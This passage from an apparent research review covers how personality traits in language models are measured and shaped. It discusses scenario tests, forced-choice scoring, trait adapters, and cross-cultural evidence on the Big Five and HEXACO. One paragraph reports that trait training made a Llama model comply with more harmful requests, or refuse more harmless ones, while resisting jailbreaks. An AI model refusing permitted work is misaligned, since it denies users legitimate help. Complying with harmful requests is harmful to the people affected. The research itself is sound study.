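**Scenario tests.** In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) built TRAIT, a test in which models choose responses to everyday situations instead of describing themselves. They had GPT-4 expand 71 questionnaire items on the Big Five and the dark triad into 8,000 scenarios. In one, a user who walks to clear their mind worries that inviting friends would spoil the peace. Two of the four options reflect high extraversion, such as inviting a friend to a mindfulness class, and two reflect low extraversion, such as walking alone. Two psychologists judged 200 options and could tell high-trait from low-trait ones 97.5% of the time.

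TRAIT presents the options in two orders and averages the results, which reduces the effect of a preference for a particular position or letter. The underlying answers are still unstable. Lee and colleagues measured how often eight older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, gave different answers after changes that should not matter.

| Change to the question | Big Five Inventory (44 items) | TRAIT, Big Five part |
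|---|---|---|
| Different instructions | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Options in a different order | 62.0% | 33.5% |
| Paraphrased item | 22.9% | 24.5% |

TRAIT is much less sensitive to option order than the questionnaire, but no less sensitive to paraphrasing. It also does not control for how good the options sound, so training a model to prefer the respectable option could shift its scores on several traits at once. And a model that recommends an option from a list may not behave that way in a long conversation.

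A forced-choice test asks which of several equally flattering statements fits best, so the respondent can't claim every virtue. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) compared this format with ordinary ratings in nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model was prompted to play 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, answering once honestly and once to make a good impression. All 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the flattering direction with ordinary ratings, but only 4 did with pairs of equally flattering statements. However, forced-choice scores matched the assigned profiles somewhat less well, perhaps partly because the test collected 30 answers instead of 60.

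Forced choice is risky for studying trait covariation because, under simple scoring, one trait's score can rise only if another's falls. If choosing a statement gives a point to its trait and none to the others, the total is fixed, and the scores for five unrelated traits that vary equally will have an average correlation of −0.25. Training that raised only extraversion would appear to lower the rest. Okada and colleagues avoided this with a statistical model in which each statement has its own hidden appeal and each choice depends on the difference in appeal between two statements. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, used simpler rank-based scores for six models, including GPT-4o and Deepseek-V3. Their test presents every block of three statements in all six orders to guard against position bias. They report higher consistency for forced choice than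 for ratings in five of the six models, but this is weak evidence that forced choice is more reliable, because they computed the two indices differently and the forced-choice index cannot fall below 0.5.

Replacing self-description with a behavioural task does not help if the task has labelled options. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, a model that favours option B looks bold when B is the risky lottery and cautious when B is the safe one. Consistency collapsed on balanced tasks just as it did on balanced questionnaires. Free writing avoids this problem because it has no options to favour. It also lets researchers compare self-reports with rated behaviour, and the two may disagree.

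Using an LLM judge to rate the writing can bring back the same difficulty. If the judge rates everything 10 points too high, comparisons before and after training are unaffected. The greater danger is that a judge's overall preference for a reply, like a human rater's, raises its ratings on every trait. The ratings would then show spillover between traits that doesn't exist in the model. Meyer and colleagues say their advice about bias also applies to models used as raters. Researchers could have one judge rate how warm a reply is and another rate how cold it is, then check whether high warmth ratings go with low coldness ratings. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) have several observer models talk to the subject model before rating it, each in a role such as friend or coworker. Averaging their ratings reduces the effect of each observer's individual biases, but not of a bias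 they all share.

### Why a trained shift may still register

Meyer and colleagues' finding concerns differences between off-the-shelf models, which may be small. Models do seem to differ in how they respond to particular content. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, analysed models' ratings of words on 14 dimensions, such as morality and arousal. They found that between 4.8 and 34.0% of the variance was specific to the combination of model and word, after separating out agreement between models and each model's lean towards one end of the scale.

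Fine-tuning can produce much larger differences than those between default models. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning also cancels out any bias that training leaves unchanged. Lee and colleagues compared Llama2-7B with Tulu2-7B-SFT, a version fine-tuned on instructions, and found that agreeableness on TRAIT rose by 22.9 points while extraversion fell by the same amount. But the original model scored between 42 and 55 out of 100 on five of the eight traits, close to the 50 expected from guessing, so the shifts may partly reflect learning to answer multiple-choice questions rather than a change in personality.

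Training can also change the bias. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model from the earlier example, and its forward mean rises from 4.2 to 4.8 while its reverse mean falls from 3.8 to 3.6. The trait estimate rises from 3.2 to 3.6, and the bias rises from 1.0 to 1.2. If the same bias affects the model's other answers, every forward-keyed scale will rise by 0.2, including scales for traits that training never touched. This could easily happen when training targets warmth or cooperation, since the examples may contain a lot of agreement.

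### A checklist for studies of trait co-movement

- **What varies?** Correlations across different models, across prompts to one model and across trained versions of one model answer different questions.
- **Do the forward and reverse items agree?** A real trait change moves their raw means in opposite directions. A study that reports only a total score from mostly forward-keyed items cannot rule out bias.
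- **Did the researchers swap the options?** This matters for scenario tests and behavioural tasks as much as for questionnaires.
- **Could flattering answers explain the pattern?** Matching the options for desirability makes this less likely.
- **Does the scoring force traits to trade off?** Simple forced-choice scores can create negative correlations.
- **Who rated the behaviour?** Look for human ratings of the same answers, and for a check that the judge does not simply give likeable replies high marks on everything.
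- **Is there a control?** Training on similar text without the target trait shows how much the scores move anyway.

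## Five or six factors: the Big Five and HEXACO in trained models

The Big Five came from the study of vocabulary. Early researchers reasoned that if a difference between people matters in everyday life, speakers will have coined words for it. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an English dictionary and found almost 18,000 words for describing people, about 4,500 of them for lasting traits. Raymond Cattell condensed that list into a few dozen clusters in the 1940s. In 1961, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal analysed ratings on Cattell's clusters for the US Air Force and found the same five factors in different groups of people. Lewis Goldberg later named them the Big Five, and in 1992 he published 100 adjectives for measuring them, 20 for each factor. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae found much the same five factors using questionnaires made of full statements.

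| Factor | Typical adjectives, high end | Typical adjectives, low end |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | talkative, bold, energetic | shy, quiet, withdrawn |
| Agreeableness | kind, warm, cooperative | cold, rude, selfish |
| Conscientiousness | organised, careful, neat | careless, sloppy, negligent |
| Emotional stability | relaxed, imperturbable | anxious, moody, irritable |
| Openness, or intellect | creative, imaginative, deep | simple, unimaginative |

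The last factor has two names because adjective studies mostly pick up intellect and creativity, while questionnaires also include questions about art, feelings and unfamiliar ideas.

The five factors are correlated in practice. The socially desirable ends of the broad scales tend to correlate positively, mostly between about 0.1 and 0.4. Conscientious people are on average a little calmer and kinder than others, and extraverts are a little more open.

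### What HEXACO changes

Goldberg and his predecessors worked mainly in English. In 2004, Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues reported that adjectives in seven other languages, including Dutch, Korean and Polish, gave six factors. The sixth, honesty-humility, runs from sincere, fair and modest to sly, greedy and boastful. Ashton and Lee built the HEXACO questionnaire around these six factors. Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are roughly the same as in the Big Five, but other characteristics move to different factors.

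| Characteristic | Place in the Big Five | Place in HEXACO |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity, modesty, lack of greed | Partly agreeableness | Honesty-humility |
| Irritability and anger | Neuroticism | Low agreeableness |
| Anxiety and fearfulness | Neuroticism | Emotionality |
| Sentimentality | Agreeableness | Emotionality |

Ashton and Lee explain the split between honesty-humility and agreeableness in terms of cooperation. People high in honesty-humility don't exploit others even when they could get away with it, and agreeable people keep cooperating even with someone who may be exploiting them. A charming swindler is low in honesty-humility but can seem agreeable. Low honesty-humility also overlaps heavily with the dark traits. Training a model to be pleasant therefore may not make it honest.

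### What would count as a match

If a fine-tuned model has the Big Five, the adjectives that group together in people should also group together when researchers train the model on them, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.85.

The side effects should also match the correlations between people in size and direction. Raising a model's conscientiousness by one standard deviation would then raise agreeableness, emotional stability and the rest by perhaps 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations, and lowering it would lower them. A developer would predict this from the correlations, but they don't guarantee that changing one trait will change the others, even in people.

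Finally, the result should hold for other models and for training data from other sources. Most studies use a single language model, the teacher, to write the training examples. If the teacher tends to write careful people as calm, its examples of carefulness will also show calmness.

### Ten adapters for five traits

Baines, Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, trained one adapter to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. They used six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each adapter started from a constitution, a short description of the intended character, such as one high in extraversion that does not vary on the other four traits. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, answered each prompt twice, once in character and once as the opposite character, and preference training taught the model to favour the first answer.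 The model then trained on its own reflections and conversations in that character.

Each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than any other, but also changed at least some of the other four. The evidence for this is strongest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only model for which an LLM judge scored all the written answers. The researchers tested the other models mostly with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test. When they combined the adapter that lowers conscientiousness with the one that raises extraversion, each of those two traits changed about as much as it had with its own adapter alone. The changes in the other three traits were harder to predict.

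The ten adapters show how far developers can move the five traits separately. They can't show that five is the right number, because Baines and colleagues picked the traits in advance. (Their separate analysis of Llama's own behaviour produced four quite different factors.)

### The control adapter

Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter with the same procedure and a constitution that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. It still changed the model's behaviour. In one test, a user wrongly insists that the model has made a mistake, and the researchers count how often the model apologises. The control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did, so most of the latter's effect may come from the training procedure rather than from agreeableness. It is unclear whether the instruction to stay neutral itself produces an unusual style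 or another part of the procedure is responsible.

This explanation doesn't cover every side effect, since some reverse when training pushes the trait in the opposite direction. Llama complied with more harmful requests after training for low agreeableness. After training for high agreeableness, it complied with fewer jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) but refused more harmless requests.

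This is the opposite of what Hunter and colleagues found when they trained models to be cooperative, even though "cooperative" is one of Goldberg's adjectives for agreeableness. The models, training data and definitions all differed. The agreeableness constitution covered altruism as well as trust and compliance, and altruism gives a model a reason to refuse. A forecast based on the name of a Big Five factor can get the direction wrong because parts of the factor can have opposite effects.

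### Which way the other traits move

Another group retrained the ten adapters on a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, and published the cross-trait figures. The numbers below come from *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* in the persona-curvature wiki (2026), which documents the group's work. The work is an unreviewed draft, and Claude compiled the wiki from code, results and chat logs.

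The researchers adapted the original constitutions and used only the preference-training stage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated 24 answers per adapter on each trait from 1 to 7, without being told which adapter had produced them. A score of +50 means the trait moved halfway from the original model's rating to the top of the scale, and −50 means it moved halfway to the bottom.

| Adapter | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Intellect |
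|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, raised | **+64** | +39 | −35 | −12 | −28 |
| Extraversion, lowered | **−21** | −4 | −9 | +27 | −6 |
| Agreeableness, raised | +7 | **+60** | −26 | +19 | −27 |
| Agreeableness, lowered | −11 | **−36** | −10 | +1 | −10 |
| Conscientiousness, raised | −4 | −5 | **+35** | +8 | −8 |
| Conscientiousness, lowered | −20 | −7 | **−48** | −33 | −27 |
| Emotional stability, raised | −7 | −8 | −6 | **+10** | −15 |
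| Emotional stability, lowered | −12 | 0 | −22 | **−26** | −16 |
| Intellect, raised | −7 | −6 | −35 | −13 | **+68** |
| Intellect, lowered | −4 | −16 | −13 | −5 | **−23** |

All ten adapters moved their own trait in the intended direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. For the typical adapter, the other traits moved a little over 40% as far as the target. That is near the top of the range that human correlations would suggest, but the comparison is rough because these percentages are not standard deviations.

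The directions of the side effects fit the human pattern much less well. Under that pattern, raising one desirable trait should raise the others, but the adapters meant to raise a trait lowered other traits in 16 of 20 cases. The adapters meant to lower a trait seem to fit better, since they lowered other traits in 17 of 20 cases. But this is weak evidence for the human pattern if most other traits fall whichever way the target moves.

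Conscientiousness and intellect fell under every adapter that targeted a different trait. The persona-curvature wiki's *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) reports three more versions of the experiment that used adapters for single adjectives instead, and both traits fell every time in all three.

One of those versions helps to explain why. The researchers moved the model's weights forwards along a trait direction to raise the trait, and backwards along it to lower the trait. Moving either way along the extraversion direction lowered conscientiousness. If that direction simply contained some carelessness, moving backwards should have made the model more careful. A likely explanation is that any sizeable change to the weights makes answers a little less careful and thoughtful, and the judge scores this as a change in personality. The original model also scored about 5.6 out of 7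 on both traits, which left more room to fall than to rise.

We can separate such a general decline from the effect of the trait itself, much as forward and reverse items separate a trait from a response bias:

effect of the trait = (change when raised − change when lowered)/2

shared effect = (change when raised + change when lowered)/2

For example, conscientiousness fell by about 1.6 points when training raised extraversion and by 0.4 points when training lowered it. The shared effect is −1.0, and the effect of extraversion itself is −0.6. When we repeat this calculation for all 20 combinations of target and side effect, 11 have the sign that human correlations predict, which is about what guessing would achieve. The signs match in both directions for two pairs of traits, extraversion with agreeableness and conscientiousness with emotional stability. The calculation uses rounded figures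 from one adapter per cell, so single values could easily change sign in a repeat. But it does not support the idea that the average human correlation predicts these adapters' side effects.

### Training on what people wrote

Both sets of ten adapters learned from examples in which a teacher tried to change one trait and hold the rest steady. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, started from human writing instead. They had 846,304 Facebook posts, each with its author's Big Five scores, and split the scores on each trait into high and low. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these posts to make five generators, one per trait. To write a line of dialogue, they added a generator's scores for each possible next word to those of an unmodified model:

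combined score = original model's score + γ × generator's score

Here γ sets the strength of the generator's influence. This produced 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 per trait, split evenly between high and low levels. A classifier trained on the Facebook posts recognised the intended trait level in 80.4% of the generators' posts, compared with 59.2% of the posts GPT-4o-mini wrote when given a prompt describing the trait.

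Li and colleagues then used the dialogues to fine-tune Llama 3 models, which are now old, with supervised or preference training. They report that the correlations between traits were closer to human ones in the trained models than in models they only prompted.

Much of this probably comes from the training data. Highly conscientious authors also tend to be more agreeable, so a model that imitates their posts learns both traits. A teacher model told to write a character who is conscientious but otherwise average removes this link or replaces it with its own associations between traits. Selecting examples by who wrote them should therefore produce more human-like spillover than writing examples to order.

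Li and colleagues measured the trained traits with two human questionnaires, whose scores may be a poor guide to behaviour. The persona-curvature researchers gave a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to Qwen3.5-4B with each of 100 adapters. The original model already agreed with almost every item. *Behaviour*, from their site Personality in weight space, shows that questionnaire scores correlated with the judge's ratings at 0.40 for extraversion and 0.32 for conscientiousness, but at −0.15 for agreeableness.

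Li and colleagues also found that models trained for high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion or low neuroticism did better on reasoning tests. They compare this to similar findings in people.

### Do five factors emerge from 134 adapters?

To find out whether five factors appear without being chosen in advance, researchers need to train many narrower traits and look for groups. *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), an unreviewed draft on the persona-curvature wiki with gaps for unfinished experiments, takes this approach. The researchers trained one adapter on Qwen3.5-4B for each of Goldberg's 100 adjectives and for 34 more from a broader list. All 134 adapters used the same 445 prompts, and a teacher model wrote the two answers to each prompt.

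The researchers measured the similarity of two adapters by the cosine of the angle between their changes to the model's weights. If training for "kind" and training for "warm" push the weights in similar directions, the cosine is positive. The 134 × 134 table of cosines takes the place of a correlation table in factor analysis. Adapters for adjectives at the same end of a Big Five factor had an average cosine of 0.24, while those for adjectives at opposite ends averaged −0.08.

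The next table shows the five factors the researchers extracted, with congruence coefficients from *Explore the chart* on the site Personality in weight space. The last column comes from a steering test in which the researchers added each factor's direction to the model's weights. It shows how far the best-matching trait moved, divided by the average movement of the other four.

| Factor in the adapters | Closest Big Five factor | Congruence | Selectivity when steered |
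|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination | Intellect | 0.68 | 4.2 |
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 | 10.1 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 | 2.8 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 | 4.4 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 0.41 | 1.1 |

None of the coefficients reaches 0.85. One reason is that the comparison uses an idealised target of +1 or −1 for a factor's own 20 adjectives and 0 for the other 80. Real factors have uneven loadings, including some on other factors' adjectives, so even human data would score below 1. A fairer test would compare the adapters with the loadings from a human sample.

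But the lowest values are poor by any standard. Consider a factor that only separates flattering adjectives from unflattering ones, with equal loadings on all 100. Its congruence with each Big Five target would be

20/√(100 × 20) = 0.447

Fearful withdrawal therefore matches emotional stability less well than a crude good-versus-bad factor would. It matches extraversion (0.34) almost as well as it matches emotional stability, and steering along it moved all five traits by similar amounts. The adapters seem to divide anxiety and introversion differently from the way people do, with a timid-to-courageous factor and a calm-to-excitable one. Warmth and imagination are much closer to their human counterparts.

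The data don't single out five factors. The persona-curvature wiki's *Factor analysis of the adapter Gram* reports that parallel analysis suggests anywhere from 5 to more than 13, depending on the assumed sample size. No sample size is correct here because the table describes changes to weights, not answers from respondents. The researchers' preferred assumption gives nine factors, but they extracted five to allow a comparison with the Big Five. Those five account for only 32% of the variance in the average adapter, so they miss most of the weight change produced by training on an adjective.

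### What the control adapters show

The researchers trained two more sets of 100 adapters as controls. For the first, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each adjective's examples, which left no consistent trait to learn. Factor analysis of this set found no factors, so the structure does not come merely from training many adapters on the same prompts.

For the second set, they gave each adjective the intact examples of a different adjective. Factor analysis now found eight factors, but these matched the adjectives' Big Five labels no better than chance. When the researchers relabelled each adapter by the examples it had learned from, they recovered the original five factors with a congruence of 0.98 to 1.00. *Geometry*, from the site Personality in weight space, reports that no component of the real data was stronger than its counterpart in this control. A strong set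 of factors therefore shows only that the training examples were coherent. The evidence for a human-like structure comes from which adjectives group together, and that grouping depends on the examples.

### Weights or training text?

The Big Five came from English adjectives, and the teacher model learned from English text. The teacher might have picked up the five factors from that text and reproduced them in its examples, which the adapters then learned from. If so, little of the five-factor structure comes from the trained model itself.

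The draft reports a test of this on two earlier sets of 100 adapters, one for Qwen2.5-3B and one for Qwen3-4B. The persona-curvature wiki's *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* describes these sets. The researchers used a small language model to convert each training answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each adjective, they subtracted the average for the rejected answers from the average for the preferred ones. They then built a table of similarities from the text alone and analysed it in the same way as the weights.

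| Big Five factor | Congruence, weights of Qwen2.5-3B | Congruence, training text |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Agreeableness | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Emotional stability | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Intellect | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The text matches the Big Five about as well as the weights do, and the two tables of similarities correlate at 0.91. Qwen3-4B adapters trained on the same examples averaged 0.74. The objection therefore holds for these two sets, as the researchers themselves concluded. Someone could have found the same approximate Big Five by analysing the examples, without training a model.

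The comparison does not cover the 134 newer adapters, and the earlier ones were weak. A judge compared each earlier adapter's answers blind with those of the original Qwen2.5-3B, and for only 71 of 105 adapters did it pick the adapter's answers as showing the trait significantly more often than chance. The result also concerns the weights, whereas developers care about behaviour.

For the newer set, the researchers gave the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B each constitution as a system prompt and recorded how its activations shifted. The factors in these shifts matched those in the adapters one-to-one, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.92. This may mean training draws on an arrangement of traits the model already had. But the same constitutions went into both the prompts and the training examples, so their wording could have produced the match. Using separately written constitutions would help settle this.

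The source of the examples may also explain why the match varies so much. Average congruence with the Big Five was about 0.75 in both earlier sets, which shared their examples, and 0.57 in the newer one, which had a different teacher, model and training recipe. If the examples do determine the structure, developers could forecast which traits will move together by comparing the wording of two training sets, which takes far less compute than training an adapter for each.

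### Evidence on six factors

The only direct test of HEXACO in language models so far uses role-play. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) had GPT-4, now an old model, play 310 characters with individual biographies and gave each a personality survey. They compared the factors in the answers with those in a human study by Ashton, Lee and Goldberg (2004). The characters' answers had a coherent structure that partly matched HEXACO, but other models gave different results. The experiment tests how well GPT-4 can predict the way people with different biographies would describe themselves. It didn't change the model's own traits, so it can't show what fine-tuning would do.

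No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model on the HEXACO traits and checked whether six factors emerge. The persona-curvature researchers trained adapters for 148 further traits, some of them from HEXACO, using the prompts from the Qwen2.5-3B examples, but they did this for another purpose and report no such analysis. A language model had also generated most of the candidate traits from memory.

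Goldberg's 100 adjectives can't settle the question because he chose them to represent five factors, and they include few words for honesty or deceit. In the draft, when the researchers extracted nine factors from the 134 adapters, the adjectives with the highest loadings on the smallest factor were "envious", "selfish", "jealous", "crooked" and "distrustful". This looks a little like the low end of honesty-humility, though only "crooked" clearly concerns dishonesty.

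A proper test could be small, because the Big Five and HEXACO group some traits differently. Researchers could train a model to be more patient, then measure its anxiety and its willingness to forgive. If the Big Five is right, anxiety should fall, because impatience and anxiety both belong to neuroticism. If HEXACO is right, forgiveness should rise while anxiety stays about the same, because patience is grouped with forgiveness. Researchers could also train a model to be gentle and check whether it flatters or deceives users less often. Under HEXACO, gentleness and sincerity belong to different factors, so a developer who wants both would have to train for both.

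## Human populations in which the five factors do not appear

Comparing language models with "human personality structure" only makes sense if people share one structure. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa argued in 1997 that they do. They compared six translations of one questionnaire, including Hebrew, Chinese and Korean, and found much the same five factors in each. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* recounts that the languages came from five distinct families, which made the result persuasive.

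In 2005 McCrae, Antonio Terracciano and colleagues extended the test to 50 cultures. They asked college students to rate someone they knew well on a 240-item Big Five questionnaire. *Personality and the Gender Gap in Self-Employment*, which reuses the data, puts the total at 12,156 people. *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, 2013) reports that average congruence with the American factors fell below 0.90 in only four of the 50 countries: India, Morocco, Botswana and Nigeria. The lowest values for any single factor were for openness in Botswana (0.53) and Nigeria (0.56).

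The people rated in this study were of all ages, but the raters were all students. The results may therefore agree across cultures partly because students around the world share expectations about which traits belong together. David Schmitt and colleagues' large study of self-descriptions (2007) also relied heavily on students, who made up all five of its South American samples. It used the English questionnaire in six of its seven African countries.

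Some defenders of the five factors allow for exceptions. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* (2023) calls personality structure a "near universal", meaning a regularity that holds in most cases.

### The Tsimane of Bolivia

About 10,000 Tsimane live in the Bolivian lowlands, where they hunt, fish and grow plantains, rice and manioc. Only a quarter of adults can read. Gurven and colleagues interviewed 632 adults in 28 villages, who averaged 1.2 years of schooling.

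Gurven and two bilingual Tsimane assistants translated the 44-item Big Five Inventory from Spanish, and another translator put their version back into Spanish to check it. Tsimane has no word for art, so the item about artistic interests mentioned playing music, singing, telling stories and drawing. The team dropped the item "has an active imagination" because they couldn't find a wording that people understood consistently. An assistant read the items aloud in private, and people answered on a five-point scale illustrated with drawings.

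The researchers compared the resulting factors with those of 2,793 US students. They used Procrustes rotation, which turns one set of factors until it fits the other as closely as possible. Although this method favours a match, the average congruence was only 0.62. They then checked whether particular groups or response habits explained the low congruence.

| Sample or adjustment | Average congruence with US students |
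|---|---|
| All 632 adults | 0.62 |
| Adults with some schooling | 0.58 |
| Adults with no schooling | 0.63 |
| Spanish speakers | 0.56 |
| Adults who speak no Spanish | 0.60 |
| Correction for acquiescence | 0.60 |
| Reverse-keyed items removed | 0.76 |
| 430 adults rating their spouses | 0.56 |

Removing the reverse-keyed items was the only change that made much difference. Some of the improvement in fit is probably automatic, because Procrustes rotation can force a closer fit when there are fewer items per factor.

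The five traits also overlapped far more than usual. Extraversion and openness correlated at 0.60, compared with the typical 0.1 to 0.4. The two scales' reliabilities were only 0.63 and 0.54, and correcting for this measurement error by dividing by √(0.63 × 0.54) gives a correlation slightly above 1. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the correction is only rough, but it suggests that the questionnaire barely distinguished the two traits.

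Gurven and colleagues argue that two dimensions, prosociality and industriousness, describe the Tsimane better than the Big Five do. Prosociality combines being outgoing, trusting, forgiving and original. Industriousness combines being energetic, thorough, persevering and inventive. Each dimension includes traits from several Big Five factors, and traits from the same factor can fall in different dimensions. For example, "original" and "inventive" are both openness items, but they belong to different Tsimane dimensions.

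The spouse ratings produced a similar pair of dimensions, with congruences of 0.89 and 0.91. When 34 people answered again about a year later, their prosociality scores from the two occasions correlated at 0.74, higher than for any Big Five scale. The correlation for industriousness was only 0.36.

The evidence for exactly two dimensions is weaker than the evidence against five. Before rotation, the first factor in the self-descriptions accounted for 21% of the variance and the second for only 5%. *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* (van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues, 2018), which Gurven co-authored, reported a general factor among the Tsimane.

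The assistant who conducted the interviews also rated how shy each person seemed. These ratings correlated at −0.58 with extraversion, but also at −0.51 with openness and −0.43 with conscientiousness. The assistant had just heard everyone's answers, so these correlations are not good evidence that the traits move together in behaviour.

### The same countries, in person and online

Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, looked for the five factors in 29 surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) For comparison, they used 198,356 volunteers from 14 of these countries who had taken a personality test on a website. The next table gives results, corrected for acquiescence, for the 23 surveys that share 15 items.

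| | Surveys | Website | US sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between items for the same trait | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Average correlation between items for different traits | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Average congruence with the US factors | 0.73 | 0.90 | – |

All 15 items loaded highest on the intended factor in only two of the 23 surveys, compared with 10 of the 14 website samples. In Vietnam, congruence was 0.69 in the survey and 0.98 on the website. Sri Lanka was an exception, with 0.71 in the survey and 0.64 on the website.

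Laajaj and colleagues conclude that culture is unlikely to be the main cause, since the five factors appear in responses to an online test from the same countries. But the website offered the test only in English, Spanish, German and Dutch, and 81% of its visitors had been to college, compared with 25% of people in the World Bank surveys that made up much of the data. A Ghanaian who takes an English personality test for fun may live more like an American student than a Ghanaian farmer. The comparison shows that nationality doesn't determine the structure, but it doesn't rule out an effect from different ways of life within a country.

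In US studies, conscientious people tend to earn more, but in 10 of the 14 World Bank surveys, the conscientiousness score did not significantly predict income. The items may not have measured conscientiousness in those surveys, so the result doesn't show that the trait is unrelated to income there.

### Schooling, acquiescence and interviewers

Acquiescence is stronger among people with less schooling. Beatrice Rammstedt and colleagues (2010) measured it in German adults as the average lean towards agreement on a five-point scale. The lean was 0.11 for highly educated people and 0.25 for those with little or no formal education. The Tsimane average was 0.23. In the same German study, the five factors were very clear among the highly educated and blurred among the less educated.

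Acquiescence can push forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for the same trait onto different factors. In the surveys that Laajaj and colleagues studied, it was strong enough to make some items correlate negatively with others meant to measure the same trait. Correcting for acquiescence reduced the number of such cases from 17 to one.

Acquiescence therefore explains part of the failure, but correcting for it did not restore the five factors in these surveys or among the Tsimane. The correction in the surveys may be incomplete, because the 15 items include no reverse-keyed ones for agreeableness or openness, so Laajaj and colleagues had to estimate each person's acquiescence from the other three traits.

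Lack of schooling can't be the whole explanation either. When Laajaj and colleagues kept only the World Bank respondents with some college education, average congruence stayed at 0.73. Congruence was higher in regions where people read better, but not when the researchers compared regions within the same country.

Interviewers also affect the scores, perhaps by reacting warmly to some answers or interpreting vague replies in their own way. In two surveys that assigned interviewers at random, the interviewer's identity explained 9% of the variation in Big Five scores in Kenya and 3% in Colombia. Laajaj and colleagues then ran an experiment with 330 Colombian farmers, some of whom answered an interviewer while the others filled in a paper form. The paper answers fitted the five factors slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant and the fit was still poor.

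The effect of translation is harder to assess. *Personality and Personality Disorders in Urban and Rural Africa* compared French and Mooré versions of one questionnaire in Burkina Faso. The French answers suggested five dimensions and the Mooré answers three or four. When the researchers extracted five factors from both, extraversion matched its expected factor better in French (0.90 against 0.77), but openness matched better in Mooré (0.88 against 0.76). A poor translation alone would not obviously produce this mixed result.

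### Comparing vocabularies

A translated questionnaire keeps the traits its authors chose. To avoid this, researchers can start from each language's own words for describing people. Boele de Raad and colleagues (2010) compared the factors from 14 such studies in 12 languages, pair by pair. On average, three-factor solutions matched across languages, but solutions with more factors did not. *Personality traits across countries* describes the three recurring factors as affiliation, order and dynamism, which resemble agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion.

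Gerard Saucier and colleagues (2014) found only two factors that recurred across nine languages, including Maasai and Senoufo. They called these factors dynamism and social self-regulation, which covers being good-natured and dependable.

These results don't necessarily contradict the six factors that Ashton and Lee found in several languages. A factor can appear in many languages but vary too much in content to match numerically between every pair of languages.

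Gurven and colleagues note that translated questionnaires produce a neuroticism factor in Italy, but studies of Italian adjectives do not. McCrae and Costa reply that adjectives don't cover every trait, so differences in vocabulary can look like differences in personality. This is a fair objection to counting factors from adjectives, but it applies equally to the English adjectives behind the Big Five.

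### Fewer roles, fewer dimensions

Gurven and colleagues suggest that the Tsimane may really have a different personality structure. A Tsimane adult succeeds mainly by producing food and getting on with other families, and each of these requires its own set of traits. In an industrial society, an accountant, a nurse and a comedian can each succeed with a different combination of traits.

Smaldino, Lukaszewski and colleagues (2019), in *Niche diversity can explain cross-cultural differences in personality structure*, turned this idea into a simulation. Each simulated person starts with random trait values between 0 and 1. The society offers M niches, which are social or economic roles, and each niche has a randomly chosen ideal value for every trait. The simulation has two steps:

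1. Each person joins the niche whose ideal profile is closest to their own, as long as it has room.
2. Each of the person's traits then moves part of the way towards the niche's ideal:

t ← t + p(τ − t)

Here t is the person's trait value, τ is the ideal value in that niche, and p is plasticity, the share of the gap between t and τ that the person closes. With p = 0.5, a person who starts at 0.6 for sociability in a niche where the ideal is 0.8 ends up at 0.7.

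Suppose there are only two niches, one that rewards people who are sociable (0.8) and organised (0.9), and one that suits people who are neither (0.2 and 0.3). If everyone adapts fully to their niche, sociability and organisation correlate perfectly, even though nothing in anyone's mind connects them. If there are also niches for sociable, disorganised people (0.8 and 0.3) and unsociable, organised people (0.2 and 0.9), and all four niches are the same size, the correlation drops to zero.

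With full adaptation, everyone in a niche has the same profile, so a population with M niches has only M profiles. These can differ along at most M − 1 dimensions, so two niches allow only one factor and three allow at most two. If the niches are equally large, the squared correlation between two traits averages 1/(M − 1), which is 1 for two niches, 0.25 for five and 0.11 for ten. With partial adaptation the correlations are weaker, but in the simulations they still fall as niches are added, and the number of factors rises.

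The simulation predicts how many dimensions there will be and how strongly traits will correlate. It doesn't predict which traits will go together, because the ideal profiles are random, so it doesn't explain why the Tsimane dimensions are prosociality and industriousness.

### Tests across nations

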